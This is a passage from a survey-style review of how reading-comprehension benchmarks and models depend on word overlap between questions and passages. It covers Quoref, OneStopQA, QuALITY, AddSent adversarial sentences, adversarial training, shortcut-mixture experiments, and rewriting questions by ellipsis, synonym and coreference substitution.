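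When Quoref was released, the best model, XLNet, had an F1 of 70.5, while the researchers scored 93.4 on a sample of 400 questions. The screening probably widened this gap, because it removed questions that a BERT model could answer but didn't remove questions because people could answer them. The BERT model used for screening would have scored zero on Quoref by construction, yet the same kind of model reached 66.4 after training on Quoref's questions. It may have learned to resolve coreference, or it may have learned patterns particular to the benchmark. Dasigi and colleagues found some evidence of such patterns. The answer was the first or most frequent entity in the paragraph for 51% of the questions BERT answered correctly, compared with 12% of those it got wrong.

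Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, found that many of Quoref's questions could be answered without connecting separate sentences. They trained a model on single sentences, keeping only the sentence most similar in meaning to each question and dropping the question if that sentence lacked the answer. The model could not have learned to link expressions across sentences from this data, yet it answered 50.7% of the development questions. That figure is an upper limit on the share that needs no such link, because the model may have learned some coreference before this training. A model trained without any questions answered 21.5%.

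One question that got past the screening is "What is the first name of the person who wants to quit their job?" In the passage, Frankie calls his employers to tell them "he wants to quit the job". His name is in the same sentence as the shared words, so string matching and a search for a person's name are enough to answer the question.

Wu and colleagues argue that screening removes only the questions that one particular model can solve. That model was trained on SQuAD, so it may have failed on some Quoref questions because they were unfamiliar rather than hard. A model trained on Quoref can learn cues that the screening model did not.

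To test this, Wu and colleagues had a student write 200 new questions about Quoref's development passages, with the two linked expressions always in different sentences. TASE, then the leading system on Quoref, scored 84.1 on the original development questions and 66.5 on the new ones. The drop is too large to be due to chance, although one person wrote all the new questions. Some of the new questions still allowed shortcuts, as the single-sentence model answered 35.4% of them.

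Quoref also shows that a benchmark can have no overlap gap and still contain shortcuts. On Quoref's development questions, TASE scored slightly lower when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question (81.7) than when it was elsewhere (84.9). On the new questions, it scored higher when the answer was in the most similar sentence (77.2 against 63.0), but only about 49 new questions were of this kind, so the size of that gap is uncertain. A neural network judged similarity by closeness in meaning, not by the number of shared words.

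### Wrong options that match the passage

In a multiple-choice benchmark, a system can also choose an answer by matching words in the options to the passage. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) gives rules for writing options so that this matching is unreliable. The paper applies them in OneStopQA, which has 486 questions about 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, each paragraph written at three levels of difficulty. The correct option usually rephrases the critical span, the part of the paragraph needed for the answer. One wrong option is based on a misreading of that span, another draws on a different part of the paragraph, and the last has no support in the text.

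One example question is "What was the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs?" The correct option is "Regulating international policy on drugs". Three of its four content words occur in the easiest version of the paragraph, which has *controls* instead of *regulating*. The option based on a misreading of the span is "Discussing whether indigenous people in Bolivia should be allowed to chew coca leaves". Seven of its eight content words occur in the paragraph if *allowed* matches *allows*, so a string matcher would choose this wrong answer.

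Word matching worked less well on OneStopQA than on RACE, a benchmark of English exams. A baseline that compares words in a moving window scored 28.2% on OneStopQA and 33.9% on RACE. Random guessing would score 25% on either. Without the passage, RoBERTa scored 37.2% on OneStopQA and 47.1% on RACE. With the passage, it scored 86.0% and 82.9%. OneStopQA's design therefore made it harder to answer by matching words or without the passage, but it did not make the benchmark harder for a strong model. RoBERTa's lower score on RACE with the passage is partly due to worse questions. Three judges agreed that 18.3% of the questions in a RACE sample had no single correct answer, compared with 3.4% for OneStopQA.

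The questions in OneStopQA still share many words with their paragraphs. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi et al., 2025) measures this overlap with ROUGE-1 precision and reports 46% for OneStopQA and 53% for SQuAD, or 38% and 49% for content words alone.

Hadar and colleagues emphasise that the critical span overlaps with the question only slightly more than the rest of the paragraph does (34% against 28%). But those figures include words such as *the* and *of*. For content words, the overlap is 29% inside the span and 15% outside it, even though the span takes up less than a third of the paragraph. A string matcher could therefore often find the right part of the text, but it would still have to distinguish the correct option from the one based on a misreading of the same span.

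*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains multiple-choice questions about articles averaging 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Question writers were encouraged to make the wrong options difficult, but were not told where to take them from. A baseline that chose the option with the largest share of its words in the article scored 26.6%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. This baseline does not measure overlap between question and article. It is also a weak test of the options, because all four may have high overlap with an article of that length.

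Pang and colleagues checked more directly whether people could answer by searching. They gave five people 40 seconds to skim each article or search it in the browser, and another five seconds to answer. The questions that most of the five got wrong formed a hard subset of about half the 6,737 questions. People with unlimited time scored 93.5% on the whole benchmark and 89.1% on the hard subset, while the best model scored 55.4% overall.

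That model read only the sentences that a trained search model had selected from the article. When Pang and colleagues instead selected sentences by the words they shared with the question, the score fell only to 53.8%. Shared words may still help find useful sentences, but the model also scored 43.3% without any of the article, so it may have made little use of the sentences it was given.

### Cost and control

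Collecting questions in these ways is expensive. QuALITY cost $9.10 per question, or about $61,000 in total, including the questions that Pang and colleagues discarded. Berzak and colleagues revised OneStopQA in four rounds and tested each question on 32 people, which helps explain why it has only 486 questions. Search engine queries cost little to obtain, but annotators have to read an article for each one and often find no short answer.

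New benchmarks also make it hard to isolate the effect of overlap. OneStopQA and RACE differ in their sources, text length and quality as well as in overlap, so a difference in scores between them has several possible causes. DuoRC is closer to a controlled comparison because it uses the same questions for two texts, but the texts and often the answers differ.

Rewriting an existing question keeps the passage and the answer fixed, so a researcher can compare the same system's answers to both wordings. This makes rewriting the better method for measuring how much a score depends on shared words, provided that the new wording asks the same thing as the old. But a rewritten question still asks about a fact that its original writer picked out while looking at the passage, so it is less like the questions of people who need information than a search query is.

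## Experiments that change the passage or the training data

Researchers can also change the passage and leave the question as it is. If a model finds answers by matching words, adding a sentence that resembles the question should mislead it, and rewording the answer sentence should make it fail. Other experiments change the training data to find out why models come to rely on shared words.

### Adding a sentence that resembles the question

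Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, appended to SQuAD paragraphs a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but is about something else. Their procedure, AddSent, has four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
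2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five online workers each correct the statement, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the real answer.

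This leaves up to five sentences per question. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder version, AddOneSent, adds one at random.

One test item uses the paragraph about Peyton Manning and John Elway from the earlier comparison of overlap measures. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", and the added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." Adding the sentence changed the answer of a voting ensemble of BiDAF networks from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

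A string matcher would not have made this mistake, because the sentence about Elway contains four of the question's content words (*38*, *Super*, *Bowl* and *XXXIII*) and the added sentence contains only two (*quarterback* and *Bowl*). But *37* and *XXXIV* probably have vectors close to those of *38* and *XXXIII*, so a network that compares vectors may treat them as near matches. If so, replacing a question's words with synonyms may leave some of this looser matching in place, even though it lowers the overlap count.

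Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Mean F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to about 47 under AddOneSent. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent and to 89.2 under AddOneSent. The AddOneSent score is the fairer measure of people, because AddSent counts the worst of up to five attempts and people sometimes make mistakes on any question. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

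The models' failures also depended on how closely the added sentence resembled the question. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, which can remove most of the resemblance if the question is short but little of it if the question is long. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases in which the BiDAF group kept its correct answer and 11.8% of those in which it lost it. The group also seemed more likely to keep its correct answer when the question closely matched the original paragraph. The two shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the kept cases and 21.0% of the lost ones.

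Even so, the drop in scores does not measure reliance on overlap alone, because an added sentence also tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant text, as long documents do. Another experiment by Jia and Liang helps to separate the two effects. A program searched for the ten words that would lower a model's score the most when added to the paragraph, whether or not they formed a sentence. When the program could choose from common English words and the words of the question, the mean F1 of four models fell from about 76 to 6.7. When it could choose only common words, F1 fell to 46.1. So adding text without deliberately using the question's words lowered F1 by about 30 points, and allowing those words lowered it by another 39. Both figures are worst cases, since the program tailored its words to each model.

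### Training models to resist the added sentence

Most SQuAD answers are in sentences that resemble the question, so training on SQuAD rarely penalises a model for matching words. Adding training examples in which matching leads to a wrong answer might correct this. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on SQuAD and on SQuAD paragraphs with added sentences generated by the first three steps of their procedure, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. In a second test, they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the particular false answers it had been trained on.

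Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues by putting the added sentence at a random place in the paragraph and drawing each false answer from other SQuAD answers of the same type. They retrained a stronger version of BiDAF with these examples making up 20% of the training data. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training data | Original SQuAD | AddSent | Added sentence first, new false answers |
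|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent examples | 83.76 | 79.55 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and varied examples | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.06 |

The varied examples made the model much more robust, but it still scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on the original questions. Wang and Bansal narrowed the gap slightly by marking words that had a synonym or antonym in the other text, which raised F1 on AddSent to 78.91. About a third of the remaining errors were answers taken from the added sentence. Most of the others were on questions that the model also got wrong without the added sentence.

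The training and test sentences were also made in the same basic way, by combining an altered question with a false answer. The model may have learned to recognise sentences made this way rather than to check whether a sentence answers the question.

Larger models resist added sentences better. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) took 19 models already trained on general text, with up to 13 billion parameters, and trained them further on the benchmark's examples. The best F1 was 84.1 on AddSent and 85.0 on AddOneSent, 9.7 and 8.8 points below the same models' scores on the ordinary test.

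Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, found a similar effect of size in two much smaller models. ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) fell from 78.16% exact match on SQuAD to 53.99% on AddSent, and ELECTRA-base (110 million) fell from 85.46% to 68.90%. Mixing AddSent examples into the training data raised ELECTRA-base's score to 88.43%, but this test used the same kind of added sentence as the training, so it cannot rule out the problem that Jia and Liang found.

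All of these models are small and learned the task from SQuAD, so a current language model that answers from instructions without fine-tuning on such a benchmark may not behave the same way.

### Rewording the passage

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, reworded the passage and left the question unchanged. Ordinary machine paraphrasing had almost no effect. BERT made 1,766 errors on SQuAD with paraphrased passages and 1,732 with the originals.

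They then deleted each word of the passage in turn, recorded how the model's confidence changed, and barred the five most influential words from the paraphrase. F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions fell from 89.96 to 84.55. Many of the barred words also occurred in the question, so the procedure lowered overlap as well as changing the passage in other ways.

Some of the 5.4-point drop may come from damaged passages. The method is described as paraphrasing only sentences that do not contain the answer, but the published example of the stronger method rewrites the answer sentence. The question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?", and in the original passage the answer is Demaryius Thomas. The paraphrase calls Thomas an "earman" and leaves out the 105 receptions. The model changed its answer to Emmanuel Sanders, but a careful reader could no longer have been sure of the right answer either.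 Two people checked 100 ordinary paraphrases and judged that 83% kept their meaning. The study also did not test paraphrases that avoid five randomly chosen words, so it does not show how much the choice of words mattered.

Human edits avoid some of these translation errors. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD paragraphs with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. Sixteen fine-tuned models, all BERT or related designs, lost at most about 1.5% of their F1. Among answerable questions, the edits left the answer sentence unchanged in 34.5% of the cases that made a model fail and 71.5% of those that all the models got right. These figures are consistent with the models relying on the wording of the answer sentence, but the editors were not trying to remove the words it shared with the question.

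The same study tested GPT-4o on 234 questions selected because the edits had caused smaller models to fail. The share of its responses that contained a correct answer fell from 93.16% to 85.9%. The edits may have made some of these questions unanswerable. People who checked a separate sample of the smaller models' failures found that 14% were invalid because the edited passage no longer supported the answer. A similar rate among the 234 questions could explain all of GPT-4o's drop.

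### Changing the share of shortcut questions in training

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested whether models rely on shortcuts because so many of their training questions allow them. They made two versions of each item, one that string matching could solve and one that required the model to recognise a paraphrase. They called the set SpM-Para, for "simple matching" and "paraphrasing", and built it from SQuAD as follows:

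1. Keep a question only if at least 75% of its non-stop words occur in the answer sentence.
2. Translate the answer sentence into German, then into Chinese, then back into English. This is called back-translation and usually produces a paraphrase.
3. Discard the item if the paraphrase has lost the answer or still contains more than 25% of the question's non-stop words.
4. For the hard version, replace the answer sentence with the paraphrase. For the shortcut version, keep both sentences.
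5. Shuffle the sentences of each passage, so that the two answer sentences in the shortcut version are not always next to each other.

This gave 7,562 pairs for training and 952 for testing. One question is "Why do these defections occur?" In the original answer sentence, most of these defections "occur because of" economic or financial factors, and in the paraphrase, most of these errors "are caused by" them. Both of the question's non-stop words appear in the original sentence, and neither appears in the paraphrase. But the example also shows a weakness of back-translation, which turned "defections" into "errors". A reader of the hard version therefore has to work out what a mistranslated word means as well as recognise a paraphrase.

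Lai and colleagues checked 20 pairs of questions from SpM-Para and 20 from a companion set, QWM-Para. Each pair has a hard version and a shortcut version. Faulty paraphrases made four of the 40 hard questions unanswerable, and six more could be answered without recognising the paraphrase, so 30 worked as intended. All 40 shortcut questions were answerable, and 36 could be solved by the intended shortcut.

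The researchers trained BiDAF and BERT-base on ten training mixtures, in which 0% to 90% of the items were shortcut versions. On SpM-Para, both models' F1 on hard test questions fell substantially as the share of shortcut items rose, while their scores on shortcut questions changed much less. Faulty paraphrases cannot explain this pattern, since the hard test questions were the same for every mixture.

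Lai and colleagues plot the SpM-Para scores but give exact figures only for QWM-Para, which tests answer-type matching instead of overlap. Questions in QWM-Para are paraphrased, and the shortcut version of each passage omits other sentences that contain a name, place or date of the type the question word asks for. BiDAF's F1 on the hard QWM-Para questions was 69 when it trained only on hard items and 55 when 90% of its training items were shortcuts.

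To compare how easily BERT learned each version, Lai and colleagues trained it on 1,000 items of one version at a time and scored it on the same items. On both datasets, it learned the shortcut version in fewer steps. On QWM-Para, it reached an F1 of 90 after 250 steps on the shortcut version and 350 on the hard one. BERT also needed fewer parameters for the shortcut version. Lai and colleagues measured this by blocking some of the units in BERT's last layer. On QWM-Para, 96 units were enough for an F1 of 91 on the shortcut version, while the hard version needed 384. The earlier layers kept their full size, so these figures measure how much of BERT's final output the task needed, not how large a model it needed.

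In SpM-Para, some of the shortcut version's advantage may come from repetition. The shortcut version has two sentences that contain the answer, while the hard version has one, so a model has two chances to find the answer even without matching words.

Lai and colleagues suggest that early success with the shortcut leaves a model with little reason to learn anything harder. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is higher when the model gives the right answers less probability. If a share s of the training items are shortcuts, then

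average loss = s × (loss on shortcut items) + (1 − s) × (loss on hard items)

Once the model has learned the shortcut, the first term is close to zero. If s is 0.9, the hard items have a weight of only 0.1, so they have little influence on further training. The training curves fit this account. The gap between shortcut and hard questions widened quickly at the start of training, then stayed wide when 90% of items were shortcuts but often narrowed slightly when only 10% were. However, BERT was trained for only three passes through the data, and Bandel and colleagues found that longer training and larger models reduce the use of overlap.

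Another, simpler explanation is that the models had too few hard items to learn from. Each mixture was the same size, so raising the share of shortcut items lowered the number of hard ones. At 90% shortcuts, SpM-Para has only about 756 hard training items. Training a model on those 756 alone would show whether the shortcut items did any harm themselves, but Lai and colleagues do not report that test.

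### Which shortcut models learn most readily

Shinoda and colleagues (2022) compared word matching with answer position (the answer is in the first sentence) and answer type, two shortcuts that do not need shared words. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on questions that all three shortcuts could solve, then tested them on questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve.

On SQuAD and Natural Questions, both models did best on questions that only the position shortcut could solve, so they had not learned mainly to match words. They had also learned more than position, because they scored higher on questions that only word matching or answer type could solve than on questions that no shortcut could solve.

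Shinoda and colleagues also measured how easy each shortcut was to learn by itself. For this they used training questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve and calculated a description length:

description length = sum of −log₂(probability of the right answer)

The model gives these probabilities for each portion of the data after training only on the earlier portions, so a low total means it learned the task from few examples. The totals below are in thousands of bits. They can be compared within a benchmark but not between the two, because the training sets differ in size.

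| Shortcut | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

Position was the easiest shortcut to learn in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD, which learned word matching most easily. For BERT on SQuAD, position was only slightly easier than word matching. Position had a large advantage only on Natural Questions, so the ranking depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

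In a final experiment on SQuAD, Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of BERT's training questions on which a given shortcut failed. When the answer-position shortcut failed on 70% of the training questions, BERT scored equally well on questions where that shortcut worked and questions where it failed. But at almost every mixture, BERT did better on questions that word matching could solve than on those it could not. They conclude that changing the mixture is not enough to stop a model from learning to match words. However, questions that word matching can solve may also be easier in other ways, as the hand-labelled SQuAD questions suggested.

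## Rewriting by ellipsis, synonym substitution and coreference substitution

The experiments so far changed the passage or the training data. A researcher can instead reword the question, either by paraphrasing all of it or by making small changes to the words it shares with the passage. Ellipsis leaves out words that the reader can supply from the passage. Synonym substitution replaces a shared word with one that means the same, and coreference substitution replaces a name or phrase with a pronoun or description that refers to the same thing. These operations do not always lower overlap, and each can make a question ambiguous or wrong.

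### A worked example

The following passage and question are invented.

Passage: "The Meridian Bridge was designed by Ana Torres and opened in 1932. It was closed in 1978 after a flood damaged its northern pier."

Question: "When was the Meridian Bridge closed after a flood damaged its northern pier?"

The question has seven content words: *Meridian*, *Bridge*, *closed*, *flood*, *damaged*, *northern* and *pier*. Five of them occur in the answer sentence and two in the other sentence. A string matcher therefore picks the answer sentence, looks for a date because the question begins with *when*, and returns 1978, which is correct. The table gives the share of each question version's content words that occur in each sentence and in the whole passage.

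| Operation | Question | Answer sentence | Other sentence | Whole passage | Matcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | When was the Meridian Bridge closed after a flood damaged its northern pier? | 5/7 | 2/7 | 7/7 | 1978 |
| Ellipsis | When was the Meridian Bridge closed? | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 1932 |
| Ellipsis and synonym | When was the Meridian Bridge shut? | 0/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1932 |
| Pronoun | When was it closed after a flood damaged its northern pier? | 5/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 1978 |
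| Ellipsis and pronoun | When was it closed? | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | 1978 |
| Ellipsis and description | When was the bridge that Ana Torres designed closed? | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 1932 |
| Ellipsis, synonym and pronoun | When was it shut? | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 | either date |

After ellipsis, the matcher follows the name of the bridge to the first sentence and answers 1932. A reader can still find 1978 by working out that *It* in the second sentence refers to the bridge. A system that guessed between the two dates would be right half the time, but the matcher is now always wrong, so the shortened question distinguishes matching from both guessing and reading.

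The pronoun has the opposite effect. Replacing the name with *it* raises the overlap with the answer sentence from 5/7 to 5/5, because the answer sentence doesn't contain the name. In general, if a question has n content words and k of them occur in the answer sentence, then

leaving out a shared word changes k/n to (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is lower unless k = n

leaving out any other content word changes k/n to k/(n − 1), which is higher unless k = 0

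Replacing a name in the question with a pronoun therefore helps the matcher whenever the answer sentence also refers to its subject by a pronoun, because the name was the only part of the question that led it to a different sentence.

Overlap with the whole passage hardly reflects these changes, because it is 7/7 for the original question and 3/3 after ellipsis, even though the matcher's answer has changed. The ratio for the answer sentence can also mislead. "When was it closed?" scores 1/1, the highest possible value, with only one shared word. A rewriter who wants to defeat string matching should count the shared words in each sentence and check that some other sentence has at least as many as the answer sentence.

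### Ellipsis

To shorten a question by ellipsis, a rewriter can proceed as follows:

1. Mark the content words that the question shares with the answer sentence.
2. Find the marked phrases that can go without making the question ungrammatical. In the example, "after a flood damaged its northern pier" can go, but *closed* cannot.
3. Look through the whole passage for any other fact that would answer the shortened question.
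4. If there is none, delete the phrase and count the shared words in each sentence again.

Most failures come from step 3. Suppose the invented passage continued, "It closed again in 1990 for repainting." The question "When was the Meridian Bridge closed?" would then have two correct answers, because the rewriter removed the words about the flood that distinguished them. A system that answered 1990 would be marked wrong, and its lower score would look like evidence of string matching. The rewriter could fix the question by adding "first", which is not in the passage, to make "When was the Meridian Bridge first closed?"

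Some benchmarks forbid omission for this reason. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language benchmarks, includes the reading-comprehension benchmark KLUE-MRC. Korean speakers often drop the subject or object of a sentence, but KLUE-MRC's annotation rules require writers to keep every grammatical component so that the question stays clear. In *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR*, Möller, Risch and Pietsch (2021) set a similar rule for GermanQuAD, a German benchmark modelled on SQuAD. They taught annotators to tell complete questions, such as "When did Israel join the OECD?", from incomplete ones, such as "What year did Albert die?"

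Both benchmarks are also meant to support search over large collections of text, where no single passage identifies which Albert the question is about. A question can safely leave out more when the system receives one passage. Omitting a clause that adds detail also differs from omitting the question's subject. "When was the Meridian Bridge closed?" has lost four shared words but still names its subject, so it would probably satisfy both rules.

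Questions can be much shorter in a conversation. Brabant, Lecorve and colleagues (2023), in *KGConv, a Conversational Corpus grounded in Wikidata*, generated about 71,000 question-and-answer conversations from facts in Wikidata, a public database. They used the language model T5 to reword questions to fit the conversation. A program accepted an ellipsis only if the shortened question was the beginning of the original and contained no name from the previous question and answer.

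With these rules, "In what geographic region is Eurasia located?" became "In what geographic region?" The previous turn of the conversation makes clear which place is meant. A question in a reading-comprehension benchmark usually has no previous turn, so if the passage mentioned two places, nobody could answer the short version. This shortening also keeps the opening words of every question, so answer-type matching would work as well as before.

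### Synonym substitution

Rewriters usually replace verbs, adjectives and common nouns, since most names and numbers have no synonyms. For each shared word, the rewriter has to find a replacement with the same meaning in that sentence and adjust the grammar around it. The replacement should not appear elsewhere in the passage, or it may create a new match with the wrong sentence.

The typical error in synonym substitution is choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. In the passage, *pier* means a support of the bridge. A thesaurus may list *dock* under *pier*, but "after a flood damaged its northern dock" would describe damage to a landing place. Replacing *closed* with *shut* is safer because the two words mean the same thing when applied to a bridge.

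Shinoda and colleagues automated the operation in their 2021 paper with WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each question in their SQuAD training set, their program did the following:

1. List every word that occurs in both the question and the passage.
2. Replace each listed word, except stop words, with a synonym chosen at random from WordNet.
3. Keep the new question if its overlap with the passage is lower than before, and discard it otherwise.

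About 76,000 questions yielded 70,000 new ones. One good result was "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?", in which *heterodoxy* replaces *heresy*. But "How many documents remain classified?" became "How many text file remain classified?" The replacement is singular where the sentence needs a plural, and a text file is only one kind of document. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that a synonym may slightly change a question's meaning. Their procedure would not catch such a change, because it tests only whether overlap has fallen.

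They mixed the new questions into BERT's training data, rather than using them as a test, to see whether the model would do better on SQuAD's existing low-overlap questions (overlap ratio of 0.3 or less). The table gives exact-match scores on the test set.

| Model and test questions | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD and synonym questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, low overlap | 70.88 | 73.60 | +2.72 |
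| BERT-base, high overlap | 73.22 | 73.08 | −0.14 |
| BERT-large, low overlap | 77.93 | 78.40 | +0.47 |
| BERT-large, high overlap | 79.33 | 77.94 | −1.39 |

The low-overlap group has only about 800 questions, so BERT-base's gain amounts to about 22 more correct answers. The change made BERT-large worse overall, with about four more correct answers on low-overlap questions and about 150 fewer on the others. On the development set, both models gained on low-overlap questions (1.19 points for BERT-base and 2.65 for BERT-large) and lost about half a point on high-overlap ones.

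Lower overlap may not fully explain BERT-base's gain. Shinoda and colleagues also trained the model on 824,000 questions produced by InfoHCVAE, a neural question generator. These questions overlapped more with their passages than SQuAD's own questions did, yet they raised BERT-base's score on the low-overlap test questions to 73.47, almost as high as the synonym questions did. They gave no such gain on the development set. The synonym questions produced the best exact-match scores on low-overlap questions for both models on both sets, which is some evidence that they helped, though the effect was small.

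Individual answers suggest what the model learned. After the synonym training, BERT-base changed its answer to the question about when Foxconn's employees killed themselves from 2009 to 2010, the accepted answer. It also answered the question about the use of iPods "aside from recreational use", which required connecting *recreational* with *entertainment* and *aside from* with *besides*. But it still answered the question about the oldest quarterback before Manning from the sentence about Manning's own record. The words that question shares with the passage lead to the wrong sentence, so knowing more synonyms does not help.

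A faulty question such as "How many text file remain classified?" adds only a little noise to a training set of tens of thousands of examples. In a test, a system could lose marks for reading it literally, so anyone who builds a test with this procedure needs to check each question.

### Coreference substitution

Coreference substitution starts from a coreference chain, the set of expressions in a passage that refer to the same thing. In the invented passage, one chain is *The Meridian Bridge*, *It* and *its*. The rewriter replaces the expression used in the question with a pronoun or a description, and checks that the new expression can refer to only one thing.

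A description usually misleads a string matcher better than a pronoun does. "The bridge that Ana Torres designed" takes its words from the first sentence of the passage, so four of the five content words in the shortened question now match that sentence. A reader has to connect the designer, the bridge and the closure across the two sentences. Dasigi and colleagues asked workers for questions that require this kind of connection when they collected Quoref. In their instructions, they used a paragraph that refers to King Unas both by name and as the last ruler of his dynasty, and asked for questions that would show whether a reader had understood that these are one person. The workers wrote new questions rather than rewording existing ones.

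Ko, Dalton and colleagues (2021), in *Discourse Comprehension*, applied coreference substitution to SQuAD questions automatically. Their program worked in four steps:

1. Join five consecutive paragraphs of an article and use existing software to find the coreference chains.
2. Look for a phrase in the question that exactly matches an expression in one of the chains.
3. Replace it with another expression from the same chain, chosen at random, or with *this*, and use a possessive form where the grammar requires it.
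4. Highlight one expression from the chain that comes before the answer in the text.

Coreference substitution changed "Of what group in the periodic table is oxygen a member?" to "Of what group in the periodic table is it a member?" The program highlighted *the element* in an earlier sentence about how oxygen atoms bind. Without the highlight, *it* could refer to any element in the text. A benchmark that used the substitution without the highlighting would therefore include some unanswerable questions.

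Ko and colleagues made 45,437 questions in this way, of which 42,021 had an answer in the text. They wanted SQuAD's questions to resemble those in INQUISITIVE, a collection of questions people asked about a highlighted phrase while reading a news article. They were not trying to reduce overlap, and must sometimes have increased it, because their program replaced names without checking where those names occurred.

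Training a model first on the altered questions raised its accuracy at finding the sentence that answers an INQUISITIVE question from 40.8% to 41.3%, or two more correct answers out of 424. Adding questions from another source raised it to 45.5%. Ko and colleagues report no comparison with unaltered SQuAD questions, so the effect of the substitution itself is unknown.

Brabant and colleagues also used coreference to make the questions in KGConv sound natural in conversation. A rule-based program replaced a name with a pronoun only if the name belonged to the fact behind the previous question and the other thing in that fact had a different gender, so that *he* or *it* could not refer to both. The program worked out the gender from Wikidata and left the name in place if it could not. A name followed by a possessive *'s* became *his*, *her* or *its*, while a name directly after *of* stayed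 unchanged. For example, "What was Nicolas Louis de Lacaille's religion?" became "What was his religion?"

They then gave these questions to the T5 model, which could introduce a pronoun, a phrase such as *this city* or an ellipsis. A program compared each new question with the original and rejected pronoun versions in which too many other words had changed. Some faulty questions still passed. "Where are World Council of Churches's headquarters?" became "Where are these headquarters?", which omits the organisation's name. A clumsy question asking whose spouse Pierre Chaunel was became "Was Chaunel his spouse?", which is a yes-or-no question.

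Fifteen colleagues of the researchers rated samples of both versions. They judged that 90% of the rule-based questions fully expressed the underlying fact together with their answers, compared with 71% of the model's. The rule-based questions also scored higher for clarity (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5) and for how natural they made the conversations (3.88 against 3.30). The raters often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa for faithfulness was 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

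This difference arises partly because the rules changed fewer questions. In the topics that people rated, the rules put a pronoun into 9% to 24% of questions, while the model changed 42% to 61%. If the questions that the model left alone were as faithful as the rule-based ones, only about 55% of those it changed fully expressed the fact. That is much worse than Brabant and colleagues' impression from examples that a large majority were acceptable.

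Even a sound substitution may leave a question answerable by a shortcut. *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021) describes a *where* question that seems to require coreference resolution. Its passage mentions two places, Germany and the United States, but only Germany goes with the verb *born*, so a system can find the answer from the expected answer type and that verb without working out who the pronoun refers to.

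### Question rewriting in the opposite direction

In research on conversational systems, "question rewriting" usually means restoring omitted words. People who ask several questions in a row leave out what they have already mentioned, and a system trained on separate questions cannot interpret the shortened ones. *Can You Unpack That?* by Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber presents CANARD, a well-known collection of 40,527 questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles, each with a version that a person rewrote to make sense alone. In a conversation about the singer Anna Vissi and her husband, "Did they have any children?" became "Did Anna Vissi and Nikos Karvelas have any children together?"

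CANARD pairs conversational questions with complete rewrites. Completing a question reverses both ellipsis and coreference substitution, and it can raise overlap, since the restored names may occur in the passage. The pairs are still useful for removing words. Brabant and colleagues trained their model partly on CANARD, with the complete question as the input and the conversational one as the output.

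CANARD also shows that pronouns account for only part of what people leave out. Elgohary and colleagues replaced the first pronoun in each question with the topic of the conversation, and only about a third of the results came close to the version a person had written.

Restoring words can also change a question's meaning. Elgohary and colleagues rejected 19.9% of the submitted rewrites, then checked 50 of those they accepted. About 95% had the same meaning as the original, and 90% were understandable without the conversation. In one failure, "Was this an honest mistake by the media?" became a question about whether a claim had come true. In another, the rewrite of "What was a single from their album?" named the band, Horslips, but not the album.

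### Instructions to question writers

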